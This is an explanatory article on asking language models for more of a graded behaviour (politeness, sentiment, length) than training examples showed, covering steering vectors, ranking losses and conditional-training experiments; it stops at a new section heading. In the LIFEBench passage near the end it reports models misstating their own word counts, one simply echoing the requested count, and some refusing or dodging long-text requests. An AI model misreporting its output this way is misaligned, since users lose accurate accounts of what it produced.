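# Asking a model for more of a learned behavior than its training examples showed

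## What it means to ask a model for more than its examples showed

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. It can learn behaviors that come in degrees, like politeness, caution or humor, from training examples ranked or graded by how much of the behavior they show. After training, it can often produce a little or a lot of the behavior on request. Users sometimes ask for more of the behavior than any training example contained, and then the model has no example of a correct reply.

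Suppose a library trains a model to answer visitors, using replies that staff have rated from 1 to 5 for politeness. If a visitor asks when the library closes, a reply rated 1 might be "Six. It's on the door." A reply rated 3 gives the time in a plain sentence. A reply rated 5 thanks the visitor for the question, gives the time and offers further help. The training range is the span from the lowest to the highest level in the examples, here 1 to 5. A user who asks for a 7 is asking the model to extrapolate, which means producing or judging a level outside the training range.

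Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines interpolation as covering any new point that is a weighted average of known points, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Extrapolation covers points that can be reached only if some weights fall outside that interval, though the weights must still sum to 1. If the known levels are 1 and 5, then 3 is interpolation because it is half of 1 plus half of 5, while 7 is extrapolation because it is 1.5 times 5 minus 0.5 times 1, which requires a negative weight. Infinitely many curves pass through the same known points, as Ord notes, so choosing a value at 7 requires some further preference, such as one for smooth or simple curves. A good fit inside the range is also weak evidence about what happens outside it. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, point out that a function built from S-shaped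 pieces can match a straight line on its training data and diverge from it not far beyond that data.

Ord's third term, hyperpolation, covers points that lie off the line altogether. Asking for a 7 may turn into this harder problem. Although the number 7 is on the same line as 1 to 5, a reply that deserves a 7 may differ from the rated replies in ways that they don't differ from each other. If the rated replies differ only in their greetings and thanks, nothing in them shows what courtesy beyond greetings and thanks would be.

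Suppose the user raises the request from 5 to 6, 7 and higher. With continued growth, the replies become more polite and still give the closing time. With saturation, the behavior stops growing but output quality holds. A user who asks for a 9 gets a good reply that is only as polite as a 5. With degradation, the behavior, the output quality or both get worse, as when the reply thanks the visitor four times and leaves out the closing time. One model can go through all three in turn, so each term describes a range of requests rather than a model.

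### Why one curve is not enough

A dose-response curve plots a measured result against the strength of the request. Telling the outcomes apart takes two such curves, one for concept expression and one for output quality. Concept expression is how strongly a judge or classifier rates the requested behavior in the output. Output quality is how coherent, relevant and correct the output is apart from that behavior. Both curves are needed because "Thank you, thank you kindly, esteemed visitor, thank you" scores high on expression despite being poor writing, and a model that ignores the request can still score high on quality.

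Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, show that replies can score much higher for the concept than for coherence even without extrapolation. They prompted Google's model Gemma 3 27B to adopt various manners, and a second model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on both measures. Professional replies averaged 94.6 for the concept and 91.7 for coherence, while sycophantic (flattering) replies averaged 95.0 and 60.2.

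As a request gets stronger, expression of the behavior and quality of the output can diverge in more than one way. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak pushed a small Llama model toward 50 different behaviors. As they pushed harder, expression of the behavior rose, peaked and fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering a model to ask particular types of question. The score for the target type kept rising, but the score for fluency and format dropped at high strength. The output degraded in both cases, but a plot of concept expression alone would have shown this only in the first.

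The score for polite nonsense depends on what the judge, usually another language model, is told to look for. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instructs its concept judge to score "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", so the string of thank-yous should do well. It scores fluency separately because models could otherwise "cheat" with fragments of relevant words. Wu and colleagues had also tried a single prompt that covered everything, but the judge then usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction.

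Combining the scores afterwards also causes problems. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, which is zero if any of them is zero. Robertson and colleagues take the ordinary average of concept and coherence, so fully polite gibberish gets 50 out of 100, the same as a sensible reply with no politeness in it. The *AxBench* judge can give only 0, 1 or 2, so once a reply scores 2, more politeness can't raise its score. The curve then goes flat and looks like saturation, though the replies may still be getting more polite. The library's raters, whose scale stops at 5, would have the same problem with a reply that deserved a 7.

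Judges' ratings of single replies are also noisy. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on about 1,200 texts. Agreement was 0.78 for presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges decided whether a modified reply was better than, worse than or tied with the original. They gave the same verdict in 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons.

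Averages are more reliable. Robertson and colleagues gave the same 88,000 replies to three judges, whose mean concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. Despite these large differences, the judges largely agreed on which settings produced more of the concept, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. So we can trust the shape of a curve under one judge more than its height, and a score of 60 in one study may mean the same as a 40 in another.

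Output quality has several parts, which can vary separately. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.30 between coherence and factual accuracy in two Llama models whose internal states the researchers had altered, so a fluent reply can still give the wrong closing time. Perplexity, a popular measure that takes little compute, is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Macocco and colleagues show that it is misleading here because repetitive text is very predictable. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency more closely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use 15 metrics, including mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Several of these can reveal off-target effects, which are changes in behaviors other than the one requested. For example, a library model that grows more polite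 might also start agreeing with visitors who have the opening hours wrong.

### Five ways to ask for more

The request for a 7 can reach a model by quite different routes.

- A control value is a number or label that accompanies every training example, so that the model learns to match its output to it. The user enters 7 where training only ever supplied 1 to 5, much as one can hand a game-playing agent a target score above any in its training records.
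- Repeated edits need a model that has learned to make a given reply one notch more polite. The user feeds each result back in and keeps going after the examples stop.
- A scorer is a model trained on the rated replies to say how polite a reply is. A search procedure, or further training of the writing model, then looks for replies with the highest score.
- A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to politeness. The user adds a multiple of it while the model writes, and asks for more by raising the multiplier.
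- A weight change is the difference that training on polite replies made to the model's weights, its stored parameters. The user multiplies this difference by a number above 1 and adds the result to the original weights.

### Activations and steering vectors

Steering acts on a language model partway through its computation. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them in a series of stages called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. At each token, the model carries a vector of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer uses that vector to compute another, which it adds to the first. This running sum is called the residual stream. The vectors a network computes in this way are called its activations, and an activation is usually written as h.

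After the last layer, the model turns h into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Raising one token's score by 1 therefore multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

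Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study the most common kind of steering vector. One runs two groups of texts through the model, one with the behavior and one without, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Averaging each group gives two means, μ₊ and μ₋, and the steering vector is their difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

For the library, μ₊ could come from the replies rated 4 and 5 and μ₋ from those rated 1 and 2. While the model writes a new reply, the user replaces h at that layer by

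h + αv

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α should make the replies ruder. Taimeskhanov and colleagues include "impolite" among their twelve concepts, and at α = 200 the most likely next tokens included "rude", "disrespectful" and "insulting". These are partly words about rudeness, and a model can produce plenty of those without writing a rude answer to anything.

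*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) starts from passages graded on the Beaufort scale of wind force, but computes its vector by averaging only two groups, calm passages at force 2 or below and storms at force 10 or above. Averaging discards most of the grading, so the vector gives the direction of increasing storminess, but no value of α is labeled "force 12".

### Where the training range ends for a steering vector

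With a control value, "beyond the training range" has an exact meaning. The examples stopped at 5, so 7 is beyond the range. Comparing the two curves is a separate step, which shows whether the reply is also more polite than any example. With a steering vector, researchers have to choose what counts as beyond the range, and they have used several conventions.

The distance between the two group means is the measure most closely tied to the examples. By construction, α = 1 moves the activation as far as the average impolite reply lies from the average polite one, and α = 3 moves it three times as far. But α = 1 doesn't mark the edge of the training range, because individual examples scatter around their mean and some polite ones lie well past it. A reply that was already going to be polite also starts near the polite end before anything is added. The size of the total change also depends on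 how many layers receive the vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added mean differences at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, where each change carries over into the next layer. All 313 replies passed a coherence threshold at α = 1, but only 63 passed at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5.

Another convention measures steering strength in units of the largest activation along the steering direction when the model processes ordinary text. Wu and colleagues, for example, set α to a chosen factor times the maximum activation in a set of test texts. A factor of 1 adds as much of the concept as its strongest natural appearance in those texts. Because this is added to whatever the reply already had, the total can exceed the natural maximum even at a factor of 1. *CorrSteer* (2025) uses a more cautious level, the average activation of a feature over outputs that solved the task.

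The third candidate is the size of the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector αv by the typical length of h at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of the current h instead. According to that paper, some such correction is necessary because a fixed α would be negligible at one place in a network and overwhelming at another. Activation size also varies between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model and up to 500 in a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations were smaller at the layer used.

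Suppose, with invented numbers, that typical activations at a layer have length 100, the polite and impolite means lie 10 apart, and the most polite ordinary text reaches 25 along the politeness direction. Steering with α = 3 adds 30, which is three times the gap between the groups, 1.2 times the natural maximum and 0.3 of the activation's length. The first two ratios suggest a request beyond the examples. The third compares the added push with the activation's length rather than with the examples. That makes it the most useful for comparing layers and models, though Raj finds that the right strength still has to be chosen for each model. It is probably also relevant to whether the push leaves the activation manifold, the region of activation space that ordinary inputs produce.

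Steering strengths can't be compared across studies without one of these yardsticks. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested strengths from −20 to 20, a range the researchers describe as arbitrary, and found a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5 where Claude 3 Sonnet kept most of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A strength of 5 was tolerable in that model, but in Qwen3.5-27B it left 4 coherent replies out of 313.

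## What ordered examples teach a model and what they leave open

The library's raters gave each reply a number from 1 to 5. They could instead have compared replies two at a time and recorded only which one was more polite, which people tend to find easier. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, argue that viewers will struggle to agree on how strongly a man in a photograph is smiling, but can more easily agree on whether he is smiling more than someone else. Enough such comparisons will train a scorer, but they leave open how it should score a reply more polite than any it was trained on.

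### From pairs to a score

Each training pair records that one item shows more of the behavior than the other. The scorer gives every item a number, and a loss function measures how poorly those numbers match the recorded order. Training adjusts the scorer to lower the loss.

Parikh and Grauman use a very simple scorer. An item becomes a list of measured features x, and its score is w·x, which means multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. Ideally w·x_A would exceed w·x_B for every pair. Finding the weights that satisfy as many pairs as possible is computationally intractable in general, so they ask for a gap of at least 1 and charge for any shortfall, written ξ:

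minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ², where w·(x_A − x_B) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0

If the more polite reply scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.4, the gap is 0.6. This falls short of 1 by 0.4, and the penalty is the square of that shortfall, 0.16. If the more polite reply instead scores 0.5 lower than the other, the shortfall is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. A gap above 1 adds no penalty. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much the ordering matters relative to that term. A further term, omitted here, pulls together the scores of items that people judged equal.

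This differs from training a classifier to separate polite replies from impolite ones and using its confidence as a score. A classifier's loss depends on which side of a boundary each reply falls on, so the order among clearly polite replies is arbitrary. In Parikh and Grauman's experiments, the ranking function captured the relative strength of an attribute better than a classifier's score did.

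Scorers for language models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model instead. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, it turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score, and the loss for a pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. Unlike the margin loss, this loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it at least a little.

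### Order does not fix the scale

Suppose a scorer ranks every training pair correctly. If we put all its scores through any increasing function, such as doubling them or taking their cube, every pair is still correct. Order alone therefore determines a score only up to an increasing transformation. Take three training items at x = 1, 2 and 3, where a higher x means more of the behavior, and a request at x = 6:

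| Score | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| log x | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| min(x, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| x up to 3, then 6 − x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All four functions rank the examples perfectly. At x = 6, the first has kept growing, the second has grown more slowly, the third has gone flat, and the fourth has fallen below its value at every example. Three of the four also give identical numbers at 1, 2 and 3, so any loss computed on those examples is the same for all three, no matter how many comparisons people make or whether they give exact grades.

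The Bradley-Terry loss does distinguish x from log x, but it depends far more here on the scale of the scores than on the shape of the curve, so it reveals little about which is right. Summed over the three pairs, the loss is 0.75 for x and 1.20 for log x, but only 0.02 for 10 log x. The margin loss has a fixed unit only because Parikh and Grauman chose to require a gap of 1. If they had required a gap of 10, every score would have been exactly ten times as large.

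When raters disagree, their comparisons can reveal the spacing of items as well as their order, provided the logistic formula describes how people choose. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1, and if 95% do, it is about 3. But where everyone agrees, the data only show that the gap is large. And the spacing of items 1, 2 and 3 still doesn't determine the score at 6.

One can supply the missing distances by assuming that levels are about equally spaced. Parikh and Grauman wanted to recognize categories from descriptions such as "furrier than a giraffe", without any images of them. If the description places a new category above a known one, they set its average score to that of the known category plus the average gap between neighboring known categories. For the library, this would put a 6 as far above a 5 as neighboring levels are apart on average. Parikh and Grauman report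 better recognition of unseen categories than with yes-or-no attributes. However, an unseen category could also lie between two known ones, so this result is weak evidence for equal spacing past the end of the scale.

### Graded comparisons in current practice

Many preference datasets now record how much better one reply is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". Engineers have mostly handled these grades with rules of thumb. Some require a wider gap between the replies' scores when the preference is stronger, using margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Others multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, or treat "significantly better" as a 95% probability. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers come from intuition and propose learning them from the data with ordinal regression.

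Ordinal regression combines a continuous score s with a set of thresholds ζ that divide it into levels. Five levels require four thresholds, and the probability of a label no higher than k is σ(ζ_k − s). The top level has no upper threshold, so the score can keep rising even though the label can't go above 5. If the threshold between levels 4 and 5 is 2, a reply with a score of 5 gets the label "5" with probability 0.95, and a reply with a score of 10 gets it with probability 0.9997.

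Afsharrad and colleagues apply this to the gap between two replies' scores, with seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They prove a version of the scale problem. If a scorer puts every training comparison in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, and the loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows. No finite solution is best, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. The scale of the scores then depends partly on the penalty's strength.

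They trained scorers from three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. Their main method had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so its lead in ranking replies is modest. It was much better than the older methods at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new comparisons, it gave the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%.

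In one test it also made fewer ranking errors than plain Bradley-Terry training (282 against 433), and its errors were smaller on average (0.50 against 3.83). The difference in error size is harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the scores small, and smaller scores produce smaller errors.

In another experiment, the researchers moved every training label by one level. Average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 with the original labels, because the learned thresholds adjusted to the shift. This helps when raters are too generous or too harsh. It also suggests that such a scorer learns little from the names of the levels, such as "7".

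### What learners do past the last example

The score at x = 6 depends on the type of learner, because the examples don't determine it. For several common learners, the score follows from their definitions.

Isotonic regression fits the labels as closely as possible with a sequence of values that never decreases. It has no basis for a higher value after the last example, so standard versions repeat the last fitted value. A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds and predicts the average label of the training examples in each group. All inputs past the last threshold fall into the same group, so they get the same prediction, which can't exceed the highest label. An ordinal classifier can't predict anything above its top class. With labels 1, 2 and 3, all three methods return at most 3 for x = 6, even if the behavior keeps growing.

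A linear model continues at the same slope beyond its training examples. If the labels are 1, 2 and 3, it predicts 6 at x = 6. If the labels are the logarithms in the table, the best-fitting line is almost exact within the training range, but at x = 6 it predicts 2.79, more than 50% above the true value of 1.79.

Neural networks can do either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The most popular such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Let v be any direction from the origin and t the distance traveled along it. As t grows, the network's output f approaches a straight line:

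f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training data, so the networks failed on squares, cosines and square roots.

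These networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input dimension was constant throughout training, or when some dimensions were always positive. The library's data would probably fail this condition too. If every rated reply is in English and about opening hours, many dimensions are fixed.

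Networks that use other nonlinear functions fail in other ways. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them from −6 to 6. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network built from sigmoids, which are bounded S-shaped functions, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, came closest between 3 and 6. In a further test at x = 200, however, a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

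Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a quite different result for networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted toward a constant close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a scorer trained to minimize squared error, that guess is the average label. The pattern held across eight datasets, three loss functions and two families of architecture, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network.

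Kang and colleagues propose that a trained network's weights respond mainly to the patterns in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output closely matched the best constant guess.

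Rocha and colleagues argue that both results are correct in their own settings. A network with few inputs, an unlimited output and no normalization continues in a straight line. Normalization rescales activations to a standard size, which stops them growing without limit, and with many inputs a distant example may leave little except the biases to determine the output. A scorer built from a language model has normalization and many inputs, so it looks more like the second case. But only one of the datasets in Kang and colleagues' study was text, and its inputs were unfamiliar in a general way, not simply stronger examples of one attribute.

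The difference matters a lot for ranking. A ReLU network that outputs 27 instead of 36 still ranks x = 6 above x = 3, so a politeness scorer with the same kind of error could still pick the more polite of two replies. A scorer that drifts toward the average would rate a reply that deserves a 7 at about 3, below replies that deserve a 5. Agents trained on ranked demonstrations can improve on the best demonstration only if the learned score keeps rising past it.

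Rocha and colleagues also give a general condition for exact extrapolation. The learner must be able to represent the true rule, and the training data must be enough to identify it. For example, a ReLU network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them won't produce the rest. Nobody knows the true rule for politeness, so we can't check the condition in advance.

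### Early tests that held out the top of a scale

Researchers tested this kind of extrapolation directly in 2019 and 2020, using networks far smaller than current ones. The networks' scores don't show what models can do now, but the comparisons between conditions are still informative.

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained small networks to recover a number's value from the vector that a language model assigns to it. After training on integers between −500 and 500, the networks were accurate on new numbers in that range and failed on larger ones. The researchers also asked a question-answering model questions such as which field goal was the longest. They added the same amount to every number in a passage, or multiplied them all by the same factor, which left the right answer unchanged. The score on such questions fell from 67.7 to 64.1 when they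 added up to 20, and to 32.0 when they multiplied by 11 to 100. Finding the longest field goal requires only the order of the numbers, so even this model's ordering became unreliable outside the familiar range.

*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) used visual puzzles. The model saw three images that followed a rule, such as a steadily growing number of shapes, and then had to choose which of four answers applied the same rule to something else, such as the color of lines. Each attribute had ten levels. In the extrapolation test, the researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 5 and tested it on levels 6 to 10, so the test images had darker, larger or more numerous objects than any in training.

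The wrong answers were chosen in one of two ways. In normal training, they were random. In contrastive training, each one followed a rule other than the correct one, so the model had to work out which rule the first three images followed. With random wrong answers, it didn't need to, because a model that never saw the first three images still reached 97% accuracy.

When the top half of the scale was held out, contrastive training gave 62% accuracy on those levels and normal training gave 43%, provided the test also had contrasting answers. When the test had random wrong answers, the figures were 45% and 44%, so the benefit depended on the type of question. Guessing would give 25%. Hill and colleagues also tested interpolation by holding out every other level. Contrastive training then gave 93% on contrasting questions, and normal training gave 89% on random ones. Accuracy on the top half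 of the scale was 31 points lower for contrastive training and 45 points lower for normal training on the same types of question, so contrastive training reduced the loss from extrapolation but left most of it in place.

Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, changed the representation instead. Their puzzles show four squares that differ in size, brightness or position, with 42 levels of each. They trained networks on levels 1 to 7 and tested them on five regions progressively farther from that range. Before comparing the squares in a puzzle, the network subtracted the average of their representations from each one and divided by the standard deviation. If the representation is simply the size, then sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and sizes 31, 32, 33, 34 become the same four numbers, so the distant puzzle matches one from the training range. This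 improved extrapolation considerably.

Normalization works because each puzzle already contains squares from the new region. A user who asks for a 7 has no replies at that level to show the model. Normalization also discards the absolute level, so in a second task, where the network had to draw the next image of a growing square, Webb and colleagues had to restore the average and the spread before it could draw the square at the correct size.

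### A direction needs only a few examples

Ordered examples make it very easy to find a direction, although they don't show what lies beyond them. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) looked for what they call rank axes. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding. A rank axis is a direction in the space of embeddings along which pictures line up in order of some attribute, such as the age of a face. The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

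They tested seven encoders on nine datasets. When they fitted the axis to all the training labels, the average correlation was 0.86 for age in one set of face photographs and between 0.73 and 0.87 for crowd size. It was 0.65 and 0.76 for aesthetic quality in two datasets. A nonlinear model did only slightly better on most attributes, so most of the ordering in these embeddings lies along a straight line. The exceptions were two head angles, turning sideways (0.43) and tilting (0.22). Retraining the whole encoder raised these to 0.97 and 0.86, so the pictures contained the information but the original embeddings had no good axis for it.

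The full set of labels was often unnecessary. Subtracting the embedding of one very young face from that of one very old face gave an axis with a correlation of about 0.75 in the same face dataset. Apart from its length, this axis is the steering vector μ₊ − μ₋ with one example in each group. Fitting an axis to a similarly small number of ordinary labeled photographs gave a correlation near 0. Extreme pairs were at least as good as ordinary labels up to about 1,000 training images.

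Sonthalia and colleagues didn't set out to test extrapolation, but one of their experiments comes close. They learned an axis for crowd size on one dataset and tested it on others, and the three datasets cover very different ranges. The numbers in brackets are the largest crowds in each:

| Axis learned on | Tested on ShanghaiTech-B (578) | Tested on ShanghaiTech-A (3,139) | Tested on UCF-QNRF (12,865) |
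|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech-B (578) | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| ShanghaiTech-A (3,139) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| UCF-QNRF (12,865) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The axis from the smallest crowds did poorly on both datasets with larger crowds, while the axis from the largest crowds worked fairly well on smaller ones. We'd expect this if a direction is less reliable beyond the range of its examples. But the middle axis lost almost nothing on crowds up to four times as large as its own. The ranges also overlap, and the photographs may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

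Language models have similar directions for numbers, and changing the activations along them changes the models' answers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 for facts such as birth years and populations, using 1,000 people or places for each property. They looked for directions along which the activations varied with the model's answers, then added multiples of these directions to the activations while the model answered questions about 100 new people or places.

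The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Along the best of six directions, the model's answer for his birth year moved in steps from 1880 to 2012. As the researchers pushed toward earlier years along another direction, the answer went from 1883 to 1619 and then back up to 1888.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.85. The same pushes also had large effects on the model's answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53, so a push toward a later birth year was almost as much a push toward larger numbers in general. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one direction for "small to large" and turn it into years or meters depending on the question. Some of the overlap is legitimate, since a person born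 later will usually die later.

A model's answers can have a high rank correlation and still be absurd, as the population results show. For the German town of Zittau, the unmodified model answered 40,000. The first small push raised this to 10 million, and further pushes raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The answer stayed there from half strength to full strength. The rank correlation was still 0.98 because the answers were in nearly perfect order.

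These results all come from inside the training range. Heinzerling and Inui had no principled way to choose how far to move along a direction, so they went only as far as the lowest and highest values in their training data. Sonthalia and colleagues likewise tested most of their axes on new photographs from the same dataset. Both studies show that a direction orders examples like those that produced it, but not how far the direction stays valid. If the model represents the attribute along a curve, a straight line that fits the examples will diverge from the curve somewhere beyond them.

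The library might be able to find a usable politeness direction from one very rude reply and one very polite one. To check that direction at level 7, it would need replies that people agree deserve a 7, and if it had those, it could simply add them to the training examples.

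## Setting a trained model's control to a level it never saw

The library has a rating for every reply, so the simplest way to let users choose a level is to show the model those ratings during training. In this method, called conditional training, each example consists of a question, a rating and a reply, and the model learns to predict the reply from the other two. After training, a user enters a question and a level, which may be one that never occurred in training.

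### Length, edits and sentiment

In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) left out part of a scale when training text generators, then requested the missing levels. The generators were far weaker than current language models, but the study is still useful because it compares several behaviors, and several ways of giving the model the requested level, under similar conditions.

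The models had three tasks. The first was to write a sentence with an exact number of tokens. The second was to paraphrase a question with a chosen amount of change, scored from 0 to 10 by how many words the two versions share. The third was to write a Yelp review with a chosen rating from 1 to 5 stars.

The researchers entered the requested number in four ways:

- A learned embedding gives each value its own vector, which training adjusts.
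- A sinusoidal encoding turns the number into a set of sine waves with different frequencies.
- The raw number goes in as it is.
- The repeated number is the raw number copied enough times to fill a vector.

They tried each with two kinds of network, an LSTM and a Transformer. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, can use all the earlier tokens directly when it processes each new one.

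For length, the models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then had to write 21 to 30. For sentiment, they trained on reviews with 2 to 5 stars and then had to write 1-star reviews. The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested value:

| Encoding | Length, LSTM | Length, Transformer | Sentiment, LSTM | Sentiment, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | 10% | 11% | 1% | 4% |
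| Sinusoidal | 9% | 13% | 37% | 15% |
| Raw number | 93% | 62% | 20% | not tested |
| Repeated number | 100% | 8% | 35% | 36% |

Learned embeddings fail because the vector for 25 never occurs in training and so keeps its random starting values. On the length task, the LSTM's mean squared error was 196, or sentences about 14 tokens off. On the sentiment task it was 15.7, close to the maximum of 16 for a 5-star review in place of a 1-star one, so the model wrote a glowing review nearly every time it was asked for a terrible one. When the model gets the raw number instead, the same weights process 20 and 25, so what the network learned about going from 15 to 20 can carry over.

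The good results for length did not hold in every test. In a second test, the models had to paraphrase questions at a chosen length. The LSTM with the raw number again did well (95%), but no version of the Transformer exceeded 8%. Short sentences were also harder than long ones. After training on sentences of 7 to 30 tokens, the LSTM matched requested lengths below 7 exactly only 15% of the time with the raw number and 55% with the repeated number. The Transformer's best result was 8%.

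Sentiment is harder to judge because the classifier that labeled the outputs was only about 65% accurate. Even within the training range, the models hit the requested rating at most 54% of the time. But they clearly had trouble with ratings above that range. When models trained on 1- to 3-star reviews had to write 4- and 5-star reviews, the best accuracy was 20%, and most of the mean squared errors were around 2. Always writing 3-star reviews would give an error of 2.5 if the two requests were equally common, so most of the models had barely moved past the top of their training range.

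### Why length is easier than style

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave the network the requested length and a running count of the tokens so far. To hit a target, the network only has to continue while the two numbers differ and stop when they match. This rule is the same for a target of 25 tokens as for one of 15, and the 25th token of a sentence needn't be an unusual word. The puzzles that Webb and colleagues normalized are similar, because comparing quantities within a puzzle made a distant region look like a familiar one.

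Sentiment has no such counter, and expressing it more strongly requires different content. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick expected the main difficulty to be words and phrases with extreme sentiment that the model had never seen in training. This is another example of Ord's hyperpolation, and politeness probably has the same problem.

The paraphrasing task suggests that a counter isn't always enough. Although the network received a running measure of how much it had changed the question, its error still grew above the training range. After training on changes of up to 7, the LSTM's best mean squared error rose from 3.0 within the range to 4.6 above it, and the Transformer's rose from 4.1 to 10.1 with the same encoding. A counter doesn't give the model the new words with the same meaning that it needs to move further from the original.

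Matching the requested length exactly is also a weak test of output quality. One of the study's sample sentences, from a model trained on sentences of at most 10 tokens, describes a man in a boat "looking at the fathers market behind a destination". The study measured perplexity on real sentences, so its scores don't show whether the longer outputs made sense.

Without a counter, much stronger models also have trouble with length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 language models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words in English, or as many characters in Chinese. They scored each reply from 0 to 100, giving 61 to a reply 10% too short and 8 to one half the requested length. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4 across all lengths, and 23 of the 26 scored below 60. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored over 40, the score for a reply about 18% too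 short.

The researchers also had the models report their own word counts. In the examples they show, the models exceeded short limits and underestimated their word counts, but fell short of long limits and overestimated their counts. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the count specified in the instruction. Reasoning models, which can draft a reply and count its words before answering, did somewhat better on short texts but still struggled with long ones. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of replies on average stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the request.

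We don't know how many 8,000-word replies these models were trained on, so this may not strictly be extrapolation. But two models with extra training for long texts scored 22 and 32 points higher at 8,192 words than the models they came from, which suggests that a lack of long examples was part of the problem. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Agents asked for a record score

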